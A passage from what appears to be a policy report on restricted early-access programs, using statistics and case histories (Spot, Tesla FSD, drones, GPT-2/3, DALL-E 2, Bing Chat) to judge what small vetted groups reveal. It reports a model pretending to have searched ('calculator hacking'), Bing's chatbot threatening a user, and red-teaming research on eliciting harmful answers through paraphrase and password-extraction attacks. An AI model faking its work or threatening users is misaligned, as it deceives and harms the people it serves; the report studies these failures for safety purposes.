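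The June order also showed that Anthropic could control access for individual organizations. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos kept their access to Mythos Preview, while Anthropic cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Such control works well once a provider knows which customer is the problem. It would not have stopped the Discord group any sooner, because Anthropic would first have had to know about the group.

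### What outsiders can learn about enforcement

The contracts show what AI developers may do about a breach, but not how often they do it. When Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it said it had seen "substantial evidence of attempted misuse of AI models," ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. The announcement does not give the number of cases or suspended accounts, or distinguish members of restricted programs from ordinary customers.

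A count of suspensions would be hard to interpret alone, because a rising number could mean that more members were breaking the rules or that the developer had become better at catching them. It would help to know how the developer learned of each breach and how long the breach had lasted. If the developer had suspended many accounts but learned of most breaches from journalists or customers, its own monitoring would still look weak.

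Developers have good reason to keep a classifier's rules secret, because an attacker who knew the exact threshold for an investigation could stay just below it. That reason barely applies to the number of suspensions in a year, from which an attacker would learn almost nothing.

Without such figures, an absence of reported breaches can be weak evidence that members followed the terms, because the public hears of a breach only if somebody notices it and discloses it. Suppose a program has 20 breaches in a year, and the developer notices 30% of them and discloses 10% of those it notices. Each breach then has a 3% chance of becoming public. If the breaches are independent and nobody else reveals them, the chance that the public hears of none is 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 54%. A program with no breaches would certainly have none to report, so a year without reports less than doubles the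 odds that the program had no breaches rather than 20.

A lack of reported breaches would be much better evidence that few occurred if the developer noticed most breaches and had committed to disclosing them. If it had a 90% chance of noticing each breach and had promised to publish every one it noticed, 20 breaches would almost certainly lead to at least one report.

The breaches that become public are also likely to be the less dangerous ones, because someone who used a restricted model to break into a hospital's computer systems would have every reason to hide it. By contrast, the people who used Mythos Preview without permission gave a journalist a demonstration, and the artists with early access to Sora wanted the public to know what they had done.

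## What a small vetted group can and cannot reveal

The fifth claim in the safety argument is that the maker can use what happens in the group to predict what will happen after broad release. How far this is true depends mostly on how common a problem is and whether it takes a malicious person to cause it. A group of 150 careful customers will almost certainly run into a fault that occurs once every thousand hours, but it probably won't include the one buyer in a thousand who wants to hurt somebody.

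### What a clean record proves

In the best case for the maker, the group resembles the public and the maker notices every incident. If a share p of users would misuse the product, the chance that n independent users include no misuser is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set a 95% upper bound on p at the value that would give a clean record a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This shortcut is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations.

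Boston Dynamics leased about 150 Spots in its early program. If no customer misused one, the 95% upper bound on the misuse rate is 3/150, or 2%. At that rate, owners would misuse 200 of the next 10,000 robots. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 users without a single misuse, which would take 150 years at 150 robots every nine months.

For very small groups, the shortcut gives a bound that is a little too high. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). OpenAI admitted about 20 customers to its GPT-5.6 Sol preview. If none of 20 customers misuses a product, the misuse rate could still be as high as 14%.

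Even these bounds are optimistic. A company that leases five robots makes one decision about whether to misuse them, so the bound should be based on the number of customers, not robots. If the 150 Spots went to 75 customers, it would be 4%. The bound also depends on how thoroughly the maker looked for misuse. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were and how long the study lasted before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If Boston Dynamics would have noticed only 30% of misuse, the bound for 150 independent users would rise to almost 7%.

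However, the upper bound of 1 in 50 is not a best estimate, and nobody seriously expects that many robot buyers to be dangerous. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should combine a count of zero with whatever else they know. Suppose an analyst initially estimates that 1 in 1,000 users will misuse the product, and gives that estimate as much weight as data from 1,000 earlier users, one of whom misused it. After 150 more users without an incident, the estimate falls to 1 in 1,150. This estimate may well be sensible, but it comes almost entirely from what the analyst believed before the program began.

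### How vetting weakens the evidence

In the earlier example, vetting cut the misuse rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,000. For a group of 150, this lowers the chance of at least one misuser from about 14% to 1.7%, so the maker has less misuse to learn from.

Vetting loses information about the public, so a clean record from the vetted group may not show whether the public is fairly safe or dangerous. The table illustrates this by applying the same vetting to three possible publics.

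| Share of the public who would misuse the product | Chance that 150 random users include no misuser | Chance that 150 vetted users include no misuser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 85% |
| 1 in 10 | Almost 0% | 16% |

With random users, a clean record is about four times as likely if the misuse rate is 1 in 1,000 as if it is 1 in 100. With vetted users it is only 1.2 times as likely, so it barely helps the maker tell which rate is right. The 2% bound for Spot applies only to people like the leaseholders. If Boston Dynamics' selection had worked as well as the vetting in the example, the same clean record would be compatible with a misuse rate of about 15% among the public.

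To correct a program's results for vetting, a maker must know how much better the chosen users are than everyone else. It can count the applicants it rejects, but it rarely learns which of them would have done harm.

A breach is more informative in a vetted group than in a random one. A group of 150 vetted users is about nine times as likely to include at least one misuser when the public's misuse rate is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in 1,000. For 150 random users, the ratio is less than six. The maker would still have to work out whether it had underestimated misuse among the public or overestimated its vetting.

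Drug companies have a similar problem with volunteers. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) notes that people who join a study may be more health-conscious than other patients, or sicker. Random assignment makes the comparison between treatments fair, but it doesn't make the volunteers resemble the patients who will take the drug later. Product makers usually don't even have a comparison group.

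### Faults that need no bad intent

Selecting participants interferes much less with the search for failure modes. Suppose a robot has a fault that occurs on average once per 1,000 operating hours, whether or not its operator is honest. If 150 robots run for 100 hours each, the maker should expect to see the fault 15 times, and the chance of not seeing it at all is less than one in a million.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives real rates of unwanted behavior for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model in ChatGPT. In 35 of every 100,000 replies, the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search ("calculator hacking"). Prohibited extremist content appeared in about 5 of every 100,000. If 150 testers received 100 replies each and used the model as the public does, they would see about five cases of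 calculator hacking and probably one case or none of extremist content. Vetted testers would presumably see even less extremist content, since few would ask for it.

Total operating hours can mislead too. The robots in the example have run for 15,000 hours in total, but none has run for more than 100. A joint that wears out after 500 hours would not fail during the program, even if it later failed in every robot sold. A clean record over 15,000 hours also rules out only fault rates above one per 5,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 robots each running for 1,000 hours a year would have 2,000 faults a year.

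The group also has to use the product in the right places. According to Boston Dynamics, early customers took Spot to decommissioned nuclear sites, factory floors and laboratories, and had it dance on stage. Many had never worked with a mobile robot. This variety should have helped expose confusing controls and tasks that did not suit the robot. The Robot Report noted when sales began that the company did not intend Spot for use near children, so early use could not show how it behaves around a toddler.

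### What early access should find and miss

The following estimates use invented frequencies and assume 150 vetted users, 100 hours of use each, a nine-month program and a maker that notices everything.

| Problem | Chance that the program reveals it |
|---|---|
| A fault that occurs once per 1,000 hours | Over 99.9% |
| A task that the product does badly for 1 in 10 customers | Over 99.9% |
| An unexpected honest use that 1 in 50 customers would think of | 95% |
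| A manufacturing defect in 1 in 100 units | 78% |
| A fault that occurs once per 100,000 hours | 14% |
| Misuse that 1 in 1,000 members of the public would commit | 1.7% |
| A social effect that takes two years to appear | None |
| An attack that somebody invents after broad release | None |

A restricted early-access program is good at finding frequent faults, poor fit to the task and unexpected honest uses, but it is likely to miss rare malicious use.

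Slow social effects depend on time and on how many people own the product, so even a very large group could not reveal them in nine months. For example, people may gradually come to trust a robot too much, or a police department may send one to increasingly minor incidents because it is available.

All these calculations hold only if users act independently and the rate being estimated stays the same, and attackers who adapt violate both conditions. If one person finds a way around a model's safeguards and posts it online, it may work for everyone who copies the text. The rate of successful misuse can then rise overnight, and earlier samples could not have measured the new rate.

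### Asking vetted experts to attack

A maker can make up for the lack of hostile users by asking trusted ones to act like them. This is a good way to deal with the rarity of malicious users. Fifty experts who spend a month trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack will make more hostile requests than thousands of ordinary customers, and the maker can fix the weaknesses they find without waiting for a criminal to expose them.

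The experts cannot show how often a failure will occur among ordinary users. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability." An expert may discover an attack that nobody would ever try, or search in the wrong place and miss an obvious one. The rate may not matter much for the worst harms. If an expert gets a model to give usable instructions for a nerve agent, the maker should fix the problem whether one user in a thousand or one in a billion would have found it.

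However, attackers outnumber the vetted testers, so they are more likely to find a well-hidden flaw. Suppose each person who looks for a flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Fifty experts working independently would have about a 5% chance of finding it before release, while 10,000 attackers would almost certainly find it afterwards.

Experts can also give up too early. AI models answer partly at random, and their answers can depend on wording, so a tester who tries one wording a few times and gets a refusal has learned little. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its single most likely answer to each. Over 10,000 sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. Another model, Phi-4,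 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance after an innocent-looking paraphrase.

### Counting trials instead of users

Defenders of small programs can also say that 150 heavy users provide far more than 150 trials. If each sends 1,000 requests to a model, the maker sees 150,000. How much these are worth depends on how alike one person's requests are. A standard approximation is:

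independent trials ≈ total requests ÷ (1 + (requests per user − 1) × similarity)

Similarity here ranges from 0, when knowing who sent a request doesn't help predict whether it will go wrong, to 1, when either all of a user's requests go wrong or none do. At 0, the 150,000 requests count as 150,000 independent trials, and if none go wrong, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 50,000 requests. At 0.1, they count as only about 1,490 trials, and the bound is roughly 1 in 500. At 1, they count as 150 trials.

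A small vetted group can reveal much about random software faults, because these may depend very little on who the user is. It reveals far less about misuse, which depends on the user's intentions. An honest engineer who sends a thousand requests about repairing a server tells the maker almost nothing about what a thief would send.

### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting failures that nobody has yet seen. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time a tester tries it and still have a small chance of complying. The researchers estimate this chance, called the elicitation probability, for each request in a test set. They then look at how it grows among the most dangerous requests.

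Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a test of 1,000 requests the most dangerous 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in requests, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst of 100,000 requests should therefore succeed about 10⁻¹·⁸ of the time, or once in 60 tries, although no request in the test came close to that rate.

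The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. The line relates a score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher, and the researchers extend the line to the larger number of requests expected after release. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate, for example, the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

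Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% did. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. To save computing time, in most tests they measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, rather than any useful answer.

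An estimate within a factor of ten is accurate enough for a developer to judge whether a problem is likely to appear at all. But the method assumes that the test requests come from the same population as the later ones and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could collect representative requests in a small beta test. Requests from a restricted program would not be representative, because vetting removes the people whose requests matter most.

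*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when a test set lacks a rare kind of request. In one experiment, users tried to make a model reveal a password, and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually strong attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, so the forecast of the model's worst failures could be far too low. On real conversations marked as toxic, the forecasts underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to predict, which reduced the squared error of the password forecasts by a factor of about 60. However, the training data has to include the rare attacks, so a developer can't use this method against a kind of attack it has never seen.

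### Newer methods

Later researchers found ways to measure small probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer to correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give an answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

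*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a safety-trained model fails when failures are rare. The method compares the model before and after safety training, then reverses and exaggerates the difference until failures become common. The failure rate measured there is used to estimate the safety-trained model's rate. With about 1,000 labeled answers, the method can estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

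Both methods need access to a model's inner workings, which developers have but most outsiders don't. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need this access. It took as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4, would consume extreme amounts of computing resources. These estimates apply to a mix of prompts that the researchers constructed. Developers can't use any of the three methods to predict how many members of the public will send a dangerous request.

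Conversations from the public can help developers predict how a new model will behave after release. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues took conversations that people had held with an earlier ChatGPT model and had a new model write the next reply. They measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in these replies and compared them with the rates after release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 put calculator hacking at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 21 times higher. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they did better for behaviors whose rates changed a lot.

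OpenAI's researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. The average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, even though people who volunteer their chats may avoid sensitive subjects. An unrepresentative group can therefore still give a useful rough estimate of fairly common problems. But nobody had screened WildChat's users for good intentions, so a vetted group could give considerably worse estimates of misuse.

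OpenAI says replaying conversations can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, behavior at that threshold would occur 5,000 times daily.

A developer with a popular public model can probably learn more about ordinary misuse of its successor from old conversations than from a few hundred vetted testers. Testers are more useful when the new model can do things the old one could not, because people have not yet had a chance to ask for them. A maker with a new kind of product has no earlier users to study. Boston Dynamics had never sold a robot to businesses before Spot, so it had no record of how ordinary buyers treat one.

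## What trials of robots, cars and drones found before wider sale

Early users of robots and driving software quickly found common technical faults, but their trials revealed much less about how ordinary owners would behave. In October 2021, Tesla's test drivers reported a serious braking fault within a day. Yet the same program ran for 15 months with software designed to let cars roll through stop signs, and Tesla removed that function only after discussing it with the regulator.

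### Spot's first customers

Boston Dynamics leased about 150 Spot robots in the nine months before US sales began, and it learned largely commercial lessons. Tech Brew (2020) reported that the company used the program to find the right industries and to improve its training and customer service. In May 2020, Boston Dynamics also released Spot 2.0, a set of software upgrades that improved the robot's autonomy, navigation and communications, according to The Robot Report. It is unclear how many of these upgrades were responses to problems customers had found.

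A year after sales began, Boston Dynamics wrote that its early adopters had helped answer the question "Can robots handle the real world?" It said later customers had used its robots in places such as a deep metal mine, the shelter over the ruined reactor at Chernobyl and an oil rig nearly 200 miles offshore. The company mentioned no misuse or malfunctions, but it was unlikely to do so in a post meant to attract customers.

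The Massachusetts State Police described Spot's faults more frankly in internal emails, which OneZero obtained and Gizmodo summarized. When officers wanted Spot to inspect a possible bomb, it went into "sit" mode. In another trial, it had what police called "front leg panic" and fell over. On a steep slope, it paced in place. All of these faults appeared during a three-month loan. They matter more to a bomb squad than to a builder, because an officer may have to approach the bomb if the robot fails.

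The police used Spot mainly as a moving camera and did not install their own software, according to WBUR. Their trial therefore couldn't show what customers might program the robot to do.

The number of independent customers the company could learn from is also uncertain. Smithsonian magazine's *Businesses Can Now Buy Spot, Boston Dynamics’ Robotic ‘Dog’* reported 150 businesses and individuals, while Boston Dynamics reported 150 robots.

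None of the public findings concerned misuse, and the best-known disputes over Spot came after US sales began. In January 2021, a month before MSCHF's paintball event, Honolulu police used a Spot to take temperatures and patrol a quarantine camp for homeless people. Civil rights advocates called this dehumanizing, according to the AI Incident Database, an online catalog of harms involving AI. The robot had not malfunctioned and the police presumably meant no harm, so Boston Dynamics could not have predicted the dispute by looking for faults or hostile customers. There was a hint during the early program, however, when someone tried using Spot to enforce social distancing, according to Smithsonian magazine.

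Police use of Spot also changed over several years, too slowly for a nine-month program to reveal. In 2019, Michael Perry of Boston Dynamics told WBUR that the company mainly wanted Spot to collect information in dangerous places, "not actually physically interacting with the space." In 2022, police in St. Petersburg, Florida, sent a Spot toward a man who had crashed his car while trying to kidnap his son, to see whether he was armed, Bloomberg (2025) reported. By 2024, Massachusetts police were using one to corner a hostage-taker.

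### Google's robot testers

Boston Dynamics later became an early tester of another company's model, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER, which helps robots interpret the space around them. *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) names it as a trusted tester, along with Agile Robots, Agility Robotics and Enchanted Tools. All four companies build robots, so they should be good at noticing when the model misjudges a distance or chooses a poor grip. But they can't show what happens when a warehouse buys a finished robot and nobody there understands the model.

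When Google DeepMind gave its On-Device model to trusted testers three months later, it said it wanted to learn about safety, but it reported nothing that the earlier testers had found. Parada advised developers to test the whole robot against a safety benchmark and to have people try to make it fail. This makes sense because the danger from a model's mistake depends on the machine it controls. The same wrong movement could spill a drink or break someone's wrist, so Google also relies on testers to report what goes wrong on their own robots. Unless Google publishes such findings, outsiders can't tell whether it learned anything about safety from the testers.

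### Drone trials run by a regulator

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, organized the country's best-known early trials of commercial drones. From 2018 to 2020, its Integration Pilot Program let a small number of state, local and tribal governments work with companies to test advanced drone operations, such as package delivery and flights beyond the operator's view. Eight of the participants then continued in a successor program called BEYOND.

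A regulator that runs a trial depends less on the maker to report problems. It can also require each company to show, before flights begin, how it will handle a lost radio link or a failed motor. But the choice of participants still limits what the regulator can learn. A delivery company that hopes for permission to expand has a strong reason to fly carefully, so the regulator learns little from its flights about the risks from a hobbyist who ignores the rules or a criminal who wants to drop something over a prison wall.

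### How Tesla chose its drivers

Tesla tested its city-driving software on public roads, among drivers and pedestrians who had not agreed to take part. The software, sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The beta began in October 2020. For the first year, Tesla limited it to roughly 2,000 people, mostly employees and devoted owners, according to Carscoops.

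Tesla then began choosing drivers by a score from 0 to 100. Tesla's *Safety Score Beta* describes the score as an estimate of how likely someone's driving is to lead to a collision. The score reflected braking, turning, following distance, collision warnings and forced disengagements. A forced disengagement happens when Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, shuts off because the driver has ignored warnings to pay attention.

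Tesla expected most drivers to score 80 or above, but the first new group was about 1,000 owners with a perfect 100. Electrek reported that Musk planned to watch them for several days before admitting owners with scores of 99 and below.

Giving the software to careful drivers first was a sensible way to limit harm, but they were also the people most likely to correct its mistakes. If the car heads for a parked truck and an alert driver brakes, there is no crash, though Tesla may still learn something from a record of the driver taking over. To predict what would happen after broad release, Tesla would have to estimate how often a less careful driver would have reacted too late.

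*Tesla Punishing Inattentive FSD Beta Testers By Taking Beta Away* (Loveday, October 2021) reported that Tesla also removed inattentive drivers from the program. Under a later rule, Tesla suspended drivers for two weeks after five forced disengagements, according to InsideEVs. The rule protected other people on the road, but it made the remaining testers even less like the public.

### What testers could publish

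During the first year, Tesla required testers to sign a confidentiality agreement. According to the technology site Motherboard, as quoted by Electrek, the agreement barred them from talking to journalists or giving them test rides. In it, Tesla also encouraged testers to consider posting fewer videos and reminded them that "there are a lot of people that want Tesla to fail."

Many testers apparently ignored the nondisclosure agreement. Jalopnik's *Tesla Does Away With The NDA On FSD Beta Footage* reported that videos of the software driving well and badly were easy to find, and that Tesla had not made YouTube take them down. Musk said he wasn't sure why the agreement existed, and Tesla dropped it with version 10.2 of the beta on October 11, 2021.

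The next day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, ordered Tesla to hand over copies of the agreements. It threatened fines of up to $22,992 a day if Tesla didn't answer fully. NHTSA (2021) said that it relies on reports from consumers to find defects, and that even limits on what testers could share publicly made its work harder.

The agreement did not stop testers from reporting faults to Tesla, so it may have done little to hinder the company's learning. It mainly made it harder for outsiders to check what Tesla learned. Testers who had promised to be selective about what they said in public might also have hesitated to complain to a regulator, even if the agreement allowed it.

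### A braking fault found within a day

Tesla's response to version 10.3 is the best example of a restricted group making a product safer. Tesla gave a detailed account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021):

- **Saturday, October 23, 2021:** Tesla released the update to its testers late in the day.
- **Sunday:** Drivers reported false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. Within hours, Tesla canceled the update on cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it disabled the warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier version of the software, or did both. By evening, its engineers had found the cause.
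- **Monday:** Tesla began sending out a corrected version.
- **Tuesday:** Tesla decided to issue a recall, which in this case meant the software update it had already sent.

The fault arose when a car came out of a low-power mode and two of its computer chips failed to communicate properly. The software could then miscalculate the speed of nearby vehicles and brake for no reason, which might cause the car behind to hit it. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. By the time it filed its report that Friday, all but 17 of the 11,704 affected cars had the fix.

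The restriction limited the number of people at risk. In February 2023, about 31 times as many cars had the beta or were due to receive it, and releasing the same fault to all of them at once would have been far more dangerous. The remedy also created a risk, because some cars temporarily had no automatic emergency braking.

A random group of owners would probably have reported the fault just as fast as the careful drivers did, because it came from the cars' computers and anyone would notice a car that brakes for no reason. Keeping the group small and being able to change the software remotely helped Tesla more than choosing careful drivers did.

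### Behavior that testers did not report

The "rolling stop" function let a car pass through an intersection with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping. Tesla introduced it in the first beta release in October 2020. Drivers had to enable it in the settings, and it worked only if the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road at the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

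According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla met with the agency twice in January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop function and, the day after the second meeting, decided to disable it. By then, 53,822 cars were affected. Tesla knew of no crashes and had received no field reports or warranty claims about rolling stops.

The lack of complaints is unsurprising. Many people drive this way themselves, and a driver who had chosen the setting would be unlikely to report the car for obeying it. Tesla had also designed the function on purpose, so it didn't need testers to discover it. The testers could still have objected to it, but they didn't, perhaps because the people most likely to object were pedestrians and other drivers, who weren't testers.

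The recall of February 2023 followed a similar pattern. It covered 362,758 cars, and Musk had by then opened the beta to any North American owner who had bought the option. NHTSA said it had found the problem in its own tests during an investigation, Michigan Public (2023) reported. The agency objected to four kinds of behavior:

- driving through certain intersections late in a yellow light
- not stopping long enough at some stop signs
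- adjusting speed poorly where the limit changed
- going straight on from lanes meant only for turning

Fortune (2023) called the recall the most serious action yet against Tesla. The company agreed to it but did not accept NHTSA's analysis, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). Tesla described the circumstances as rare and stressed the driver's responsibility to supervise the car and intervene. It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries. The earliest claim dated from May 2019, long before the beta began, so at least some probably had other causes.

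Tesla's argument is reasonable if drivers nearly always intervene in time. NHTSA considered the risk unreasonable because some drivers would not. Settling the dispute would require data on how attentive ordinary owners are, which a group that Tesla had chosen and policed for attentiveness could not provide.

### What wider use revealed

Tesla sold Autopilot without requiring a safety score, so NHTSA's investigation of that system shows how ordinary owners behave. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could tell how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

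NHTSA found that "foreseeable driver misuse" had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal Autopilot crashes. The agency meant that drivers relied on the system too much, not that they intended harm. The drivers who crashed had passed the checks Tesla then used to confirm they were paying attention. A suspension rule based on similar checks could therefore miss many distracted drivers.

The crash counts for the FSD beta are harder to interpret. NHTSA identified 15 crashes up to August 2022, none fatal, and 60 in the following year, one fatal. Monthly crashes rose about sevenfold, but the number of cars with the beta grew by about as much between January 2022 and February 2023, so the counts don't show that later drivers were less safe than the selected drivers before them. Investigators also had less detailed records for many of the later crashes.

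Tesla did not know about every crash. It received data mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. A car with a damaged antenna or no phone signal might send nothing. A low crash count in Tesla's data would therefore have been weak evidence of safety even if the testers had resembled the public.

Some weaknesses led to known crashes only after many more people had the software. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which glare, airborne dust or something similar may have impaired the car's cameras. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software did not detect the problem or warn the driver until immediately before impact. About 2.4 million cars had the software, or roughly 270,000 for each known crash, so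 a group of 2,000 testers would have been very unlikely to have even one such crash.

Glare is common, and Tesla's software may often have failed to recognize it. Testers who saw the road clearly could have braked without realizing that the car had missed anything. A small program might still have found this weakness if Tesla had sent trained drivers into low sun and dust and compared what they saw with what the software detected.

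Tesla began developing an improvement in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash. By its own analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its internal data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency thought this could have led to under-reporting.

The table shows how four of these problems were discovered, using figures from NHTSA's records. The times for the last two are upper estimates because the software changed often and it is unclear when each problem first appeared.

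| Problem | Cars covered | What brought it to light | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden braking | 11,704 | Testers' reports | Less than a day |
| Rolling stops | 53,822 | Tesla's meetings with NHTSA | 15 months |
| Four kinds of risky driving | 362,758 | NHTSA's own tests | Up to 27 months |
| Missed glare and dust | About 2.4 million | Crash reports | Up to about three years |

Concerns about traffic violations returned after the 2023 recall. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into cars using FSD that had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. It listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) described further deaths in crashes where one of the two systems was reportedly active. Redactions in the federal records limited what the public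 could learn about these crashes.

### Tesla's invited robotaxi passengers

In June 2025, Tesla started a paid robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with about a dozen cars. The first passengers were mostly investors, analysts and influencers whom Tesla had invited, according to Fortune (2025). Several passengers posted videos of the cars behaving unexpectedly, and NHTSA contacted Tesla a day after the launch. Shepardson reported in *US safety agency contacts Tesla on robotaxi issues seen in online videos* that the videos appeared to show one robotaxi using the wrong lane and another speeding.

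Because the passengers could publish what they saw, the regulator could judge it for itself, even if the passengers weren't hostile to Tesla and didn't think they were reporting a fault. A confidentiality agreement like the one for the early FSD beta might have delayed this, if passengers had obeyed it.

Tesla also planned to keep the robotaxis away from bad weather and difficult intersections, and it did not accept passengers under 18. These limits reduced the danger, but they also meant the first rides could not test the conditions Tesla had excluded.

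By October 2026, there were about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis, and NHTSA was considering a petition about their alleged speeding in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists only four incidents, none of them crashes, and the agency had not yet decided whether to investigate. If the cars do speed there, the first passengers had little chance of noticing, because the service began in late June, when most American schools are closed.

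## What previews of AI models found before wider release

Previews of AI models have revealed some problems that developers did not expect, as Tesla's beta did. But most published safety figures for the newest models come from developers' own tests, and outsiders can see little of what preview users contributed. Project Glasswing uncovered more than 100,000 flaws in software that the model examined, not in the model itself.

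### GPT-2, GPT-3 and DALL-E 2

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to write fake news and spam. Over the next nine months, it published larger and larger versions and gave some research groups early access. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. When OpenAI published the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

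OpenAI's search for misuse of GPT-2 provided only weak evidence that the model was safe. People ran the published versions on their own computers, so OpenAI had no logs and had to look for signs of misuse in public places such as online forums, where a spammer had no reason to mention using the model.

OpenAI could see much more of how people used GPT-3, because it hosted the model itself. It had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which governments or political groups secretly spread propaganda. In a March 2022 review, it said it had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Real users had therefore revealed misuse that OpenAI had not foreseen or had expected to be rare. However, OpenAI had dropped the waiting list in November 2021, so the review doesn't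 show how much of this misuse the private beta alone would have revealed.

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2, an image generator, to a limited group in April 2022. By mid-May, users had made more than three million images. OpenAI reported that its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and that human reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations. Confirmed violations were therefore at most about 15 in every 100,000 downloaded or shared images.

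That rate is a poor measure of how often people tried to break the rules, because it excludes requests that OpenAI's filters refused before the model generated an image. It also excludes forbidden images that the automated system missed.

### An early complaint about Bing Chat

In November 2022, Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine with a small number of people. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, was rude to one user and said that reporting it was useless, and the user complained on a Microsoft support forum. On February 7, 2023, Microsoft launched a new version, built on a stronger OpenAI model, and began admitting people from a waitlist. Within ten days, the chatbot had threatened a user and told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse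 the model, and it soon limited conversations to five turns.

A pilot user had reported hostile behavior more than two months before it made the news. That doesn't prove Microsoft should have foreseen everything that came later, since one forum post is easy to miss and the company described Sydney as the codename of a chat feature based on earlier models. But even when a small pilot reveals a problem, it helps only if the report reaches someone who can fix it.

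The problems were much more obvious in the February preview, partly because Microsoft had let in journalists and other people who deliberately provoked the chatbot. Roose kept it talking for two hours, which friendly business customers would have had little reason to do.

### Claude for Chrome and hidden instructions

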